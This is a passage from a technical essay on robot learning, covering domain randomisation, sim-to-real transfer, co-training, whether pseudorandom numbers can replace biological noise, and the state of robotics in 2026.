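Jakobi's noisy simulations of 1995 had much the same purpose as domain randomisation. The version that engineers use with neural networks dates, according to He and Xu, from 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures. The textures, lighting and camera positions varied at random and the pictures did not look realistic, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. In 2018, Peng and colleagues randomised mass, friction, damping and delay instead of appearance, and a real arm then pushed objects to their targets without further training.

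In the same year, Tan and colleagues found that randomising the physics was not enough to make a four-legged robot's policy work on the real machine. The policy transferred only after they improved the simulator's model of the motors and randomised what was still uncertain. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the usual equations for the motors with a neural network trained on data, and their four-legged robot could then get up after a fall.

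Also in 2019, OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Training begins with narrow ranges for the randomised parameters, and the program widens them as the policy improves, so that each new difficulty is one the policy can nearly handle. A policy that faced the widest ranges from the start might never succeed often enough to learn.

### Which variations help

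Engineers often randomise many things at once, so it is hard to tell which matter. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, separated the effects in more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They used a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For each of five tasks, such as pressing a bell or stacking two bowls, the model learned from 100 simulated demonstrations and no real ones. The table shows its average success on the real robot across the five tasks.

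| What varied in simulation | Drawn once per attempt | Redrawn at every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | – |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% | – |
| Lighting | 13% | 14% |
| Background | 15% | 21% |
| Camera position | 21% | 27% |
| Table height | 27% | – |
| All five | 38% | – |

Varying the table height and the camera position helped more than varying colours and light. A model trained at only one table height can learn to lower the gripper by a fixed distance, whereas varied heights force it to locate the objects visually. Varying appearance helped more when Jin and colleagues varied geometry as well.

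Redrawing the background or the camera position at every frame worked better than drawing it once per attempt. This differs from the cup example, in which the robot benefited from constant friction, because the policy should ignore the background and so loses nothing when it keeps changing. The model also chose its movements from the current image alone, so it could not use earlier frames to work out the camera's position. Jin and colleagues kept the table height and the irrelevant objects fixed within each attempt, because moving them would have disrupted the task.

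Reinforcement learning in a simulator produced most of the improvement even without randomisation. It raised a similar model's average success from 5.6% to 33.4%, and randomising all five factors raised it to 42.8%. More realistic images also helped, although most of that gain came from the first improvement in realism. Even the best of these policies failed on more than half of its attempts.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, randomised the starting state of each attempt. The gripper could start away from the object, next to it, holding it in the air, or with the object almost at its goal. The policies learned to finish the task first from the states nearest the goal and later from the earlier ones, although nobody had arranged the states in order. Like shaping in animal training, this puts a reward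 within the learner's reach.

Trained with the same general reward for every task and no demonstrations, the policies succeeded 90% to 95% of the time at inserting a peg, screwing in a table leg and fitting a drawer in simulation. A second network then learned to do the tasks from camera images, using 80,000 simulated attempts. On a real robot, it succeeded 85% of the time with the peg, 56% with the leg and 15% with the drawer. A policy that copied 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the policy trained in simulation had 800 times as many examples, but simulated examples are much easier to produce.

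The drawer task shows a clear sim-to-real gap, since the same image-based policy succeeded 84% of the time in simulation. On the peg task, success was higher on the real robot (85%) than in simulation (55%), so the simulated and real tests were probably not equally hard. Yin and colleagues had also measured the friction, inertia and delay of the real robot's joints before training, and varied the simulated values around those measurements.

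*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that randomising the motors' response had no clear benefit on the real bicycle. Giving the bicycle a random speed and rotation at the start of each attempt was much more useful, because the policy then learned almost immediately to ride forward without falling.

### The cost of ranges that are too wide

Wider ranges are more likely to include the real-world values, but they make a policy more cautious. In the cup example, with a friction range that starts at 0.4, the robot could use a single force of 3.75 newtons. Extending the range down to 0.2 doubles that force to 7.5 newtons, even if the robot never handles a cup that slippery.

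Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, measured this drawback with a pendulum that a motor swings upright. A simulated pendulum with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5 stood in for the real one. The learner was not given these values, and the initial guess for both was 1.0. Scores were negative, and scores closer to zero were better.

A policy trained on the initial guess scored −771. One trained on the full range from 0.3 to 3.0, which contained the true values, scored −749, a difference that could be due to chance. Taking ten short measurement runs on the "real" pendulum and training on the estimated values raised the score to −344. Once any measurements were available, adding a random range around the estimate made the policy worse, and the widest range lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

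The setup favoured measurement. Only two numbers were unknown, and the simulator used the correct equations, which never happens with a real robot. The policy also seems to have had no memory, so it could not work out which pendulum it was controlling. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful when the simulator's equations are wrong. Even in their experiment, randomising over a wide range helped when the initial guess was very poor and no measurements were available.

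They advise measuring what can be measured and randomising the rest, which is also how Tan and colleagues got their four-legged robot to walk. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same advice for tasks that need speed or precision. Even a little measurement can help a lot. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, discuss a project that used less than four minutes of real data to find the simulator settings that best matched a humanoid's arms and hands. Eight of ten policies trained with the best-matching settings could grasp a real object, and none of those trained with the worst-matching settings could.

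Ranges that are too narrow also hurt performance. *GzDRL* (2026) describes two policies trained to balance a pole on a simulated drone, one with fixed physics and the other with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10%. The policy trained with varied physics scored slightly lower in training (398 against 428) but higher when the physics also varied in the test (643 against 440). The test was another simulation with similar variation, so it doesn't show that the policy would transfer better to a real drone.

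The kind of variation can matter more than the amount. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that learned to open a cabinet in an exact digital copy of the real scene. It always succeeded in the copy but only 25% of the time in reality. Stronger randomisation of the copy raised real success to 55%. Training on "digital cousins", scenes with similar rather than identical cabinets, raised it to 90%.

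Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *HyperSim* that choosing the randomisation ranges often takes expertise and tedious trial and error. Language models can now do part of this work. He and Xu describe DrEureka, a system in which a language model writes both the reward and the ranges. Its results matched those of human designers, and it also taught a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which nobody had designed a reward by hand.

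### Adding real data

Engineers can also narrow the gap by training on simulated and real demonstrations together, an approach called co-training. The policy minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

L = αL(simulated) + (1 − α)L(real)

Here α is the chance that a training example comes from the simulator. The simulated examples cover many situations, and the real ones keep the policy accurate for the actual robot and camera.

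*Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) compared a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations with one trained on the same demonstrations plus about 1,500 simulated ones. Success rose from 52% to 86%, with the largest gains in conditions that the real demonstrations did not cover. A closer match between simulation and reality added 18 percentage points on average.

Adding a few real demonstrations to simulated ones also tends to help. In *DEXTERA* (2026), which covers tasks that require skilled hand use, co-training raised average success on physical robots from 29.2% to 61.9% and improved the result in 17 of 18 comparisons. Dong and colleagues report a rise from 75% to 95% with a few dozen real demonstrations, but they ran only 20 trials per policy, so the difference is four successes.

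*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that success on one humanoid task was highest, at 95%, when 99% of the training examples were simulated. It fell to as little as 60% when the simulated share rose to between 99.5% and 99.9%. Pointing the simulated camera in a different direction from the real one lowered success on the same task to 70%.

Adding real data to simulated data does not always improve the result. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk and handle objects using 100 real demonstrations and either 400 or 800 simulated ones. On one task, doubling the simulated demonstrations raised success from 45% to 55%, but a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone did better. The paper suggests that simulated and real images still looked too different for the policy to combine them well.

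### Errors that no range contains

Randomising a parameter helps only if some value of it makes the simulator behave like the real robot. Simple motor models leave out some properties of real motors. Friction in a joint can change with the joint's speed, a gearbox can respond differently depending on which way it last turned, and a motor's force can vary slightly with its angle. If the simulator has no parameter for these effects, the engineer cannot randomise them.

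Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, build on the fact that changing any of a simulator's physical parameters has the same effect as adding some extra torque (turning force) at the joints. Ordinary randomisation can produce only the extra torques that the simulator's equations allow. Cha and colleagues instead generate them with a small neural network, which receives the robot's current state and gets new random parameters at the start of each attempt. The policy has to learn to walk despite these torques.

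The training then covers effects that no one has modelled, as long as they resemble the output of some network of this kind. The resulting policies worked on a 180-centimetre, 100-kilogram humanoid and withstood unfamiliar friction and rough ground better than policies trained with ordinary randomisation. The network is chosen at random, but within an attempt the same state always produces the same torque, so the disturbance isn't noise. An older method adds random forces directly to the joints, including forces that change from moment to moment, and it can work about as well as ordinary randomisation with less tuning.

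Soft objects are harder. A robot described by He and Xu learned to handle cloth in randomised simulations and succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest real task, but only about 40% of the time at folding a cloth diagonally. It had learned to see the cloth and make roughly the right movements, but not how the material behaves. In the cloth studies He and Xu reviewed, wider randomisation narrowed the gap between simulation and reality least. Changing what the robot learned in simulation, such as teaching it to fling a cloth open instead of pulling it flat, narrowed the gap more. The studies used different tests, so this comparison is rough.

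### Whether this copies anything that noise does in animals

Domain randomisation is a way to train a robot without knowing the exact properties of the world or of its own hardware. If an engineer knew the exact friction, mass and delay that a robot would meet, the best simulator for that situation would use only those values, as the pendulum experiment suggests. Random variation helps in training only because the real values are unknown or will change. This fits the tolerance reading of "depends on noise", as does the fact that people grip an unpredictable load more tightly.

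Liu and colleagues add random errors to simulated sensor readings so that the policy won't rely on precision the real sensors lack. Unlike the noise in stochastic resonance, these errors don't make a faint signal easier to detect. The physical robot's sensors already have errors, so nobody needs to add more when it runs.

Random starting states overlap more with exploration, because they help a policy find rewards it would seldom reach by varying its movements. But they vary where an attempt begins, which a bird or a person usually cannot choose so freely. Someone learning to screw in a table leg cannot begin thousands of attempts with the leg already halfway in.

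Domain randomisation also loosely parallels sampling-based inference. The distribution p(ξ) resembles a prior over possible worlds, and a policy with memory behaves as though it were updating that prior when the robot senses a cup slipping. But the random draws happen in the simulator during training. The finished network can go from evidence to action without sampling, so it is closer to a brain that represents uncertainty without noise.

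## Whether artificial randomness can replace biological noise

Engineers use computer-generated random numbers for exploration noise, the starting vectors of generative policies and the varied simulations of domain randomisation. Premise 3 of the argument for delay is that robots lack useful noise and cannot easily replace it. This holds only if computed numbers work worse than physical noise or take too many resources to produce.

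### How a program makes random-looking numbers

A pseudorandom generator repeatedly applies a fixed rule to numbers it keeps in memory, called its state. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From a starting value (the seed) of 1, it produces 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and 1, then repeats. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

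The toy generator passes a test that counts frequencies, because every number from 0 to 15 appears equally often. It fails a test that compares consecutive numbers, because odd and even numbers alternate. Generators in everyday use have much larger states. Python's default, Mersenne Twister, needs 624 integers and a position marker, according to *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026). Statisticians check such generators with batteries of more than a hundred tests.

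A physical generator instead measures a process that nobody can predict in practice, such as electrical noise in a transistor or the state of a quantum particle. Its output cannot be repeated on demand, which engineers usually consider a drawback. Bertrand and colleagues give the example of a network that reaches 91% to 94% accuracy in most training runs and 74% in one. To find out whether the starting weights or the order of the data caused the failure, a researcher has to reuse the same random choices.

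### Why a learning rule cannot tell the difference

The songbird learning rule in Zai's model uses the reward and the size of each variation, but not its source. If a transistor and a program supplied the same list of numbers, a learner would make the same updates from both.

In practice the two lists differ, so the comparison depends on their statistics. The rule needs variations that average zero, have a suitable spread, and do not vary in step with anything else that affects the reward. The toy generator would fail the last condition because its alternation between odd and even numbers could match an alternation in the arm, such as tiredness on every second reach, but a better program avoids this.

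The same reasoning applies to any learner or sampler. If a simulated robot reliably learned more from physical noise than from a certain generator, anyone could identify an unknown source as one or the other by training the robot on it and checking the score. The training would then be a statistical test that the generator fails. Cryptographers design generators so that no test of practical length should be able to distinguish their output from true randomness. Nobody has proved that any generator meets this standard, but everyday encryption relies on some generators meeting it.

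*Learning from Pseudo-Randomness With an Artificial Neural Network* (2018) is weak evidence on the other side. It reports that small networks predicted the next bit of some pseudorandom sequences slightly better than chance. If that is right, those sequences have a flaw that a stronger generator could avoid.

Physical noise has a clearer advantage when someone is trying to predict the numbers. Bao, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Securing generative artificial intelligence with parallel magnetic tunnel junction true randomness*, fed random bits from tiny magnetic switches into an image generator and cut its insecure outputs by a factor of up to 18.6. They compared this with low-quality random numbers, so the result does not show that physical bits are better than those from a good software generator. The security advantage also does not carry over to a robot reaching for a cup, because no one is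 trying to predict its movements.

### Experiments that changed the source

In *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, Antunes (2025) compared seven pseudorandom generators, with 30 runs each, on several tasks. The task closest to robotics was CartPole, in which a program learns to balance a pole on a simulated cart and earns one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500.

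| Generator | Average score on CartPole |
|---|---|
| Very poor (fails 125 of 144 statistical tests) | 9 |
| Two better generators of the same simple type | about 72 |
| Mersenne Twister, PCG, Philox and the C language's built-in generator | 285 to 328 |

The differences within the top group were not statistically significant. Bad random numbers can therefore ruin learning, but the benefit of better ones seems to level off. The ranking does not closely follow the test results. One of the generators that scored about 72 fails only a few tests, and the C generator, which Antunes included as a lower-quality option, scored among the best. Some of the gap may come from how the program used the numbers. On recognising handwritten digits, the very poor generator reached 94.4% accuracy in one program and all the others reached about 97.5%, while a second program showed no significant differences.

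In *On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators*, Bird, Ekárt and Faria (2019) tested a physical source of randomness, which Antunes did not. For each problem, they trained 25 neural networks whose starting weights were set with random numbers from a quantum processor and 25 whose weights were set with pseudorandom numbers. The networks with quantum numbers did better by 2.82% at classifying brain recordings, 0.92% at one image task, 0.1% at recognising accents and 0.02% at reading digits. Models built from random decision trees did worse with quantum numbers, by 0.12% and 0.28%.

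Those differences are hard to separate from luck. In one study that Bertrand and colleagues describe, changing only the seed moved a network's accuracy by almost 2% in the worst case. Heese, Wolter and colleagues (*On the effects of biased quantum random numbers*, 2021) also suspected that hardware errors, which make a quantum computer produce slightly too many zeros or ones, might explain the earlier gains. They collected about 300 million bits from a 65-qubit IBM machine and compared starting weights generated from quantum and pseudorandom numbers, using biased and unbiased versions of each. They found no statistically significant difference.

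Antunes also reviews a study of dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. True randomness improved the results on some datasets and worsened them on others, as would happen by chance if the source of randomness made no difference. But all of these comparisons used networks that classify data, and nobody appears to have compared physical and pseudorandom noise in a robot learning to move.

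### What the numbers cost

A humanoid robot with 30 joints needs 1,500 random numbers a second if each joint gets a new one 50 times a second. If generating each number takes about ten arithmetic operations, that is 15,000 operations a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, at about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so generating the robot's noise would use less than a billionth of the chip's capacity.

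The computation required is very different if every synapse needs its own random draw. With a common estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses, one event a second at each would take 10¹⁴ draws a second. The estimates Carlsmith reviews are often higher. One has 240 trillion synapses receiving 5 spikes a second, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ events a second, and another has 10¹⁵ synapses at 10 spikes a second. He considers many of the firing rates too high, which is a reason to prefer the lower totals.

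| Where the noise enters | Draws a second | V100 chips at full speed, at 10 operations a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 30 joints, 50 times a second | 1,500 | less than a billionth of one |
| 30 joints, 1,000 times a second | 30,000 | 3 billionths of one |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, once a second | 10¹⁴ | 10 |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 5 times a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 |

The estimates in the last two rows are optimistic, because no chip runs at full speed in practice and random-number routines suit some chips poorly, but accelerators released since 2017 are several times faster. Generating noise for a whole brain would take a rack or more of equipment, which is far too much for a robot to carry but modest for a data centre.

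*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a supercomputer. To save memory, it uses a generator that recomputes each synapse's target, strength and delay from a seed whenever the cell before it fires. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original, with little effect on running time. The generator peaks at 112 billion operations a second on each of a node's 608 cores, or 6.8 × 10¹³ per node. At that rate, with ten operations a draw, 10¹⁴ random draws a second would occupy about 15 nodes. Fresh physical noise could not replace the generator here, because each synapse has to come out the same every time.

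There is little reason to think a robot needs the larger figure. Zai's songbird model needed only one random draw for exploration each time a bird sang the syllable. Noise from individual synapses largely averages out before it reaches a limb, so a program only has to supply the noise that remains.

### What the hardware can do for free

Brains don't spend extra energy to produce noise. An ion channel opens at random because it is small and warm, whereas a digital chip uses energy to suppress the noise in its transistors and then more to compute numbers that imitate it. Ten V100 GPUs draw roughly 3,000 watts, and the whole brain uses about 20. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) gives a typical synapse a 25% chance of releasing transmitter when a spike arrives, and suggests that the brain may maximise information per unit of energy, accepting unreliable parts as a result.

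Several groups build electronics that use their own physical noise to compute. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, and its switching varies randomly from one cycle to the next. *Energy Efficient Knapsack Optimization Using Probabilistic Memristor Crossbars* (2024) describes a chip design that reads a row of memristors and records 1 for each reading above the average and 0 for the rest. Those bits decide which changes a search algorithm tries. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) reports that using device noise in this way removes the need for a separate random number generator. Thermodynamic chips use noise for the whole calculation. Heat makes their circuits move randomly between states, and the chip's design sets how often they visit each one.

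*Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) describes a memristor generator that uses less than a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per random bit. Two fair bits can imitate a synapse that releases neurotransmitter a quarter of the time, since both are 1 in a quarter of draws. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, the generator would need up to 200 watts, which is far less than the V100s need but could equal the power use of ten brains. According to the same survey, the evidence for such devices ranges from calculations to only a small number of finished chips.

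The saving from noisy hardware matters only for a controller that uses many random numbers. *Synaptic Sampling of Neural Networks* (Aimone, Severa and Smith, 2023) describes a network that does. Each connection is a weighted coin flip, so repeated runs show how uncertain the network is, and its accuracy nearly matches an ordinary network's. If robots came to rely on controllers like this, noisy hardware could determine whether the controller can run on a battery, but it would not give the robot any ability that a larger conventional chip couldn't.

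Another argument for physical noise is that it acts through the body. A random twitch in a muscle fibre pulls on a tendon, shifts a joint and changes what the skin senses, whereas a number added to a policy's output enters at a single point. Evolution and growth could also have tuned the noise, the springiness of the muscles and the sensitivity of the skin to one another. If so, copying only the noise into a stiff, motor-driven arm might bring none of the benefit.

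Engineers could reproduce much of biological noise artificially. A program can add noise inside each motor's fast control loop, at the 30,000 numbers a second listed in the table, and vibrating insoles already deliver noise to the skin. The body then filters the noise in the same way whatever its source. Training can also tune the noise, as Chiappa's method does when it varies muscles together. Software cannot add a springy body with good touch, but that is a hardware limit rather than a lack of randomness. Noise that arises all over a body would also act as execution noise, which usually slowed learning in the experiments on people.

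In *Informational Embodiment*, Pitti, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2024) take the body's contribution seriously but don't attribute it to noise. They argue that animals can move accurately despite intrinsic noise and imprecise parts because many crude parts can together carry as much information as one fine part. For example, ten on-off actuators have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, the same number as a single motor with 1,024 positions.

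Engineers can also use real nerve cells. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys two decades of experiments in which living cultures on electrodes controlled physical or simulated robots. These cultures have biological noise, but they also rewire themselves and use very little energy, so a success would not show that noise was the reason.

### Robots built on fluctuation

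Researchers at Osaka University and elsewhere in Japan have built robots based on the idea that a system can use noise to find solutions. They call this approach Yuragi, the Japanese word for fluctuation, and modeled it on the bacterium *E. coli*, whose cells appear to use random fluctuations to switch to a better-adapted state when their surroundings change.

Ide and Nishikawa (2018), in *Muscle Coordination Control for an Asymmetrically Antagonistic-Driven Musculoskeletal Robot Using Attractor Selection*, applied it to a robot finger with three joints and four air-driven muscles, three that bend it and one that straightens it. Each control variable x follows

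dx/dt = A × f(x) + (1 − A) × η

Here η is noise, and f(x) pulls x towards the nearest of 11 preset values between 0 and 1, called attractors. The activity, A, measures success, from 1 when the fingertip is at the target to 0 at the greatest distance. If that distance is 10 centimetres and the fingertip is 3 centimetres away, A is 0.7 and the noise has a weight of 0.3. At half a centimetre the weight is only 0.05, so the finger settles. The controller needs no model of the muscles.

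The finger had 30 seconds to bend to one position and 30 to straighten to another. A controller that searched for all four muscle pressures separately reached an activity of 0.96 when bending but failed to straighten the finger. A second controller, which searched for a balance between opposing muscles at each joint, reached 0.91, took 13 seconds longer, and also failed to straighten it. A third searched for a single overall balance and two numbers that divided the bending force. It succeeded at both tasks, with activities of 0.95 and 0.97, and later at a sequence of four tasks.

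The three controllers used the same kind of noise, so the difference came from how they grouped the muscles. Ide and Nishikawa did not test the finger without noise or with another search method, so their results do not show how much the noise contributed. More importantly for premise 3, the control program computed the noise, even though molecular fluctuation inspired the method.

The approach has worked on larger machines. Sugahara, Nakamura and colleagues (2010), in *Generating Circular Motion of a Human-Like Robotic Arm Using Attractor Selection Model*, used it to control an arm modelled on human anatomy. *Guided Self-Organization in a Dynamic Embodied System Based on Attractor Selection Mechanism* describes a robot that shifts between random and regular movement as its situation changes. Both demonstrations involve simple movements, and robots trained with the methods of the last two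 sections now do much harder tasks.

*Spatial Partial Functionalization of Neural Networks based on Noise Fields* (Ikemoto and DallaLibera, 2026) describes a network that cannot work without noise. Each unit compares its input with two random numbers and fires only if the input exceeds exactly one of them. If F is the chance that the input exceeds a random number, the unit fires with probability 2F(1 − F), which is 0.5 when F is 0.5 and 0.18 when F is 0.9. Without noise, the two comparisons always agree and the unit stays silent, so switching noise on in different places selects different parts of the network.

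A network can replace the random comparisons with the deterministic formula 2F(1 − F). With one layer of units, the two versions give the same result on average, but with several layers their results differ. If noise in one layer makes F in the next either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance, the next unit fires 18% of the time. The deterministic version passes on only the average input, for which F might be 0.5, and gives 50%. A deep network trained without noise therefore needs further training before it works with noise. The noise does affect the calculation here, but it comes from pseudorandom numbers.

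### Exploring without noise

Some robots explore without any noise. Sándor, Martin and Gros, in *The Role of the Sensorimotor Loop for Cognition*, simulated a ball that rolls by shifting three weights inside it, each controlled by one artificial neuron. The neurons inhibit one another with a strength that changes with recent activity. For some parameter settings, the combination of neurons, body and floor is chaotic. The ball then wandered through a maze and pushed blocks around as though playing, although the simulation contained no random numbers.

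Chaos alone is not a good search method. The ball learned nothing, and after hitting a wall one version switched to rolling in circles too wide for the maze. *Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (2016) describes a controller that produced more useful behavior in a muscle-driven arm. When the researchers attached a half-full bottle, the arm began to shake it, and when they attached a pendulum, the arm settled into swinging it in a circle. Schumacher's controller, which helped policies learn to move a 120-muscle ostrich, works similarly.

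A physical robot always has some noise, which chaos would amplify, so only a simulation can exclude noise completely. The simulated ball shows that varied, exploratory movement does not require noise.

### An experiment that would separate the views

A laboratory could train identical robot arms to pick up a cup by trial and error, differing only in their source of variation: a physical circuit, a pseudorandom program, a recording of the physical circuit played back, a chaotic controller, or none. The researchers would match the size and speed of the fluctuations and their correlation between joints, and give each arm a record of its own variations.

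If the hardware reading is right, the arm with fresh physical noise should learn best. If the variability reading is right, the first three should learn equally well and the arm with no variation should do worst. The recording is a useful control because it has the same statistical properties as the physical noise but is fixed in advance. If fresh noise beat the recording, the reason would probably be a link between the noise and the arm's current state, such as its heat or load.

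To test the argument about the body, the researchers would need an arm with noisy, muscle-like actuators. They would measure its noise, build a quieter version with the same springiness, and add the measured noise by computer. If the second arm learned more slowly than the first, that would be the first direct evidence that the source of the noise matters.

The experiment would need about 900 attempts with each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 85% at the usual significance threshold. Trials on physical robots often have 10 or 20 attempts. Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next, so each arm would have to learn the task from scratch many times.

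## What holds robots back, and whether noise is on the list

Premise 4 of the argument for delay is that robots' lack of useful noise is a bottleneck. This claim is more about robots than about brains, so testing it requires knowing what robots can already do and what their builders think limits them.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots are much better at moving around than at handling things. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots already deliver food, drive trucks in mines and inspect structures under water, while most robotic handling of objects is still confined to the laboratory. A robot can cross a room while 10 centimetres off course, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

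Among handling tasks, success depends heavily on how simple and predictable the job is.

| Task | Best evidence in February 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists | Commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% over one hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed | Works in the laboratory |
| Folding laundry | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Works in the laboratory |
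| Inserting small objects | About 52% on a set of challenge tasks that included turning a key | Severe limits in the laboratory |
| Assembling furniture | A robot positions planks, and a person drives the screws | Early research |

Uniform items are even easier. One company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed quality checks.

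Sales of humanoid robots have grown faster than their usefulness. Manufacturers shipped about 15,000 of them in 2025, nearly 90% from Chinese companies, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review. The humanoids Agility Robotics has deployed move bins and do other simple jobs. The Neo, a $20,000 home robot from 1X, still needs a remote human operator for most tasks. The Chinese firm UBTECH sent more than 1,000 humanoids to factories in 2025, but Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game* quotes a UBTECH roboticist as saying that deployment "is still at an early stage".

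Progress is nevertheless rapid. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November, the roboticist Joydeep Biswas said that humanoids at RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, now fall less often and can play without people following them around. Fifty-five humanoid teams took part in 2026. Biswas credits a combination of better hardware, better algorithms and training in simulation. The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* describes a humanoid that ran at 12.66 metres a second in August, faster than Usain Bolt's record, and then crashed into a wall. Biswas still thinks it "absolutely not the case" that functioning humanoids exist.

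Videos of robots are poor evidence either way. Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a clip may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot do. Two results from 2026 are more informative because the developers published their success rates and methods.

### A model that attempts untrained tasks

In April the startup Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a successor to the π0 model that Pan and colleagues retrained. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and controls many kinds of robot from camera images and written instructions. It is a generative policy that produces 50 actions at a time, in five steps.

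π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). It succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. In one test, it succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training included no laundry folding with those arms. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control.

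Physical Intelligence also asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no demonstrations. *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that the robot completed only part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The company then trained a second network on those instructions, and the robot could do the task without a person instructing it.

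The task was not entirely new to the model. A long search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related recordings from a public collection. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are really unseen in such a large dataset. They argue that recombining familiar skills is still valuable because a user could ask for a new task instead of collecting demonstrations of it.

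### Coding agents that train robots

In *ENPIRE*, a project by the chipmaker NVIDIA and two universities, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) improve a robot's policy in two stages. They used eight stations, each with two robot arms and its own agent.

1. With human feedback, the agents wrote programs that kept the arms within safe limits, judged whether an attempt had succeeded, and put the objects back for the next one. To learn to judge a task, they needed only a few minutes of recorded successes and failures.
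2. Without human help, the agents read research papers, changed the training code, ran the robots, studied the failures and tried again. They copied successful ideas from one another.

The resulting policies reached 99% success at pushing a T-shaped block into place, organising pins in a box, and cutting a zip tie. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed to get a near-perfect pin policy from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, but the agents used disproportionately more computation.

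The 99% is less impressive than it looks because a trial counted as a success if the robot succeeded within eight attempts. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time on each one would succeed at least once in eight attempts 99% of the time (1 − 0.56⁸). They were not independent, since the robot could see how the last attempt had failed. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from a mistake is a skill, which is reasonable when the robot can try again, as with a zip tie, but not when it drops a glass. For tasks that needed precise contact, the reset programs also placed the robot at the start of the hardest step, so the success rate did not always cover the rest of the task.

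In his newsletter *Import AI 463*, Clark calls the examples "suggestive at best". He notes that the method only works on tasks that a program can score and reset. A program can check whether a zip tie has been cut far more easily than whether a kitchen is clean.

All three coding agents the project compared solved the T-block task in simulation using hand-written rules, but two failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to friction, robot dynamics and object movements that vary unpredictably from trial to trial. Here unpredictable variation is something the robot has to overcome, as the tolerance reading of "depends on noise" assumes.

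### The obstacles that roboticists name

**Robots have too little physical data to learn from.** Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-author of *ENPIRE*, described a "100,000-year data gap" in 2025. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model, and nobody has a comparable record of robots at work. Goldberg expects robots to need even more data than language models.

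Robots could close a gap of that size by recording their experience as they work. If all 15,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 worked 20 hours a day, they would record about 12,500 years of experience in a year and 100,000 years in eight. A million robots would take about six weeks. Shah (2026) reports in *They're coming for our bodies* that Elon Musk hopes Tesla will make a million Optimus robots every year. But companies will buy a million robots only if they are already useful, and most of the recordings would show the same few jobs.

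Variety in robot data seems to matter more than quantity. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their data, π0.7 did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random 20% did much less harm.

**Touch and dexterous hands.** Rodney Brooks, who has built commercial robots for decades, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are training humanoids mainly on video, which leaves out touch. The hairless skin of the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. A person feels a cup begin to slip before seeing it move, but most robots have to rely on cameras.

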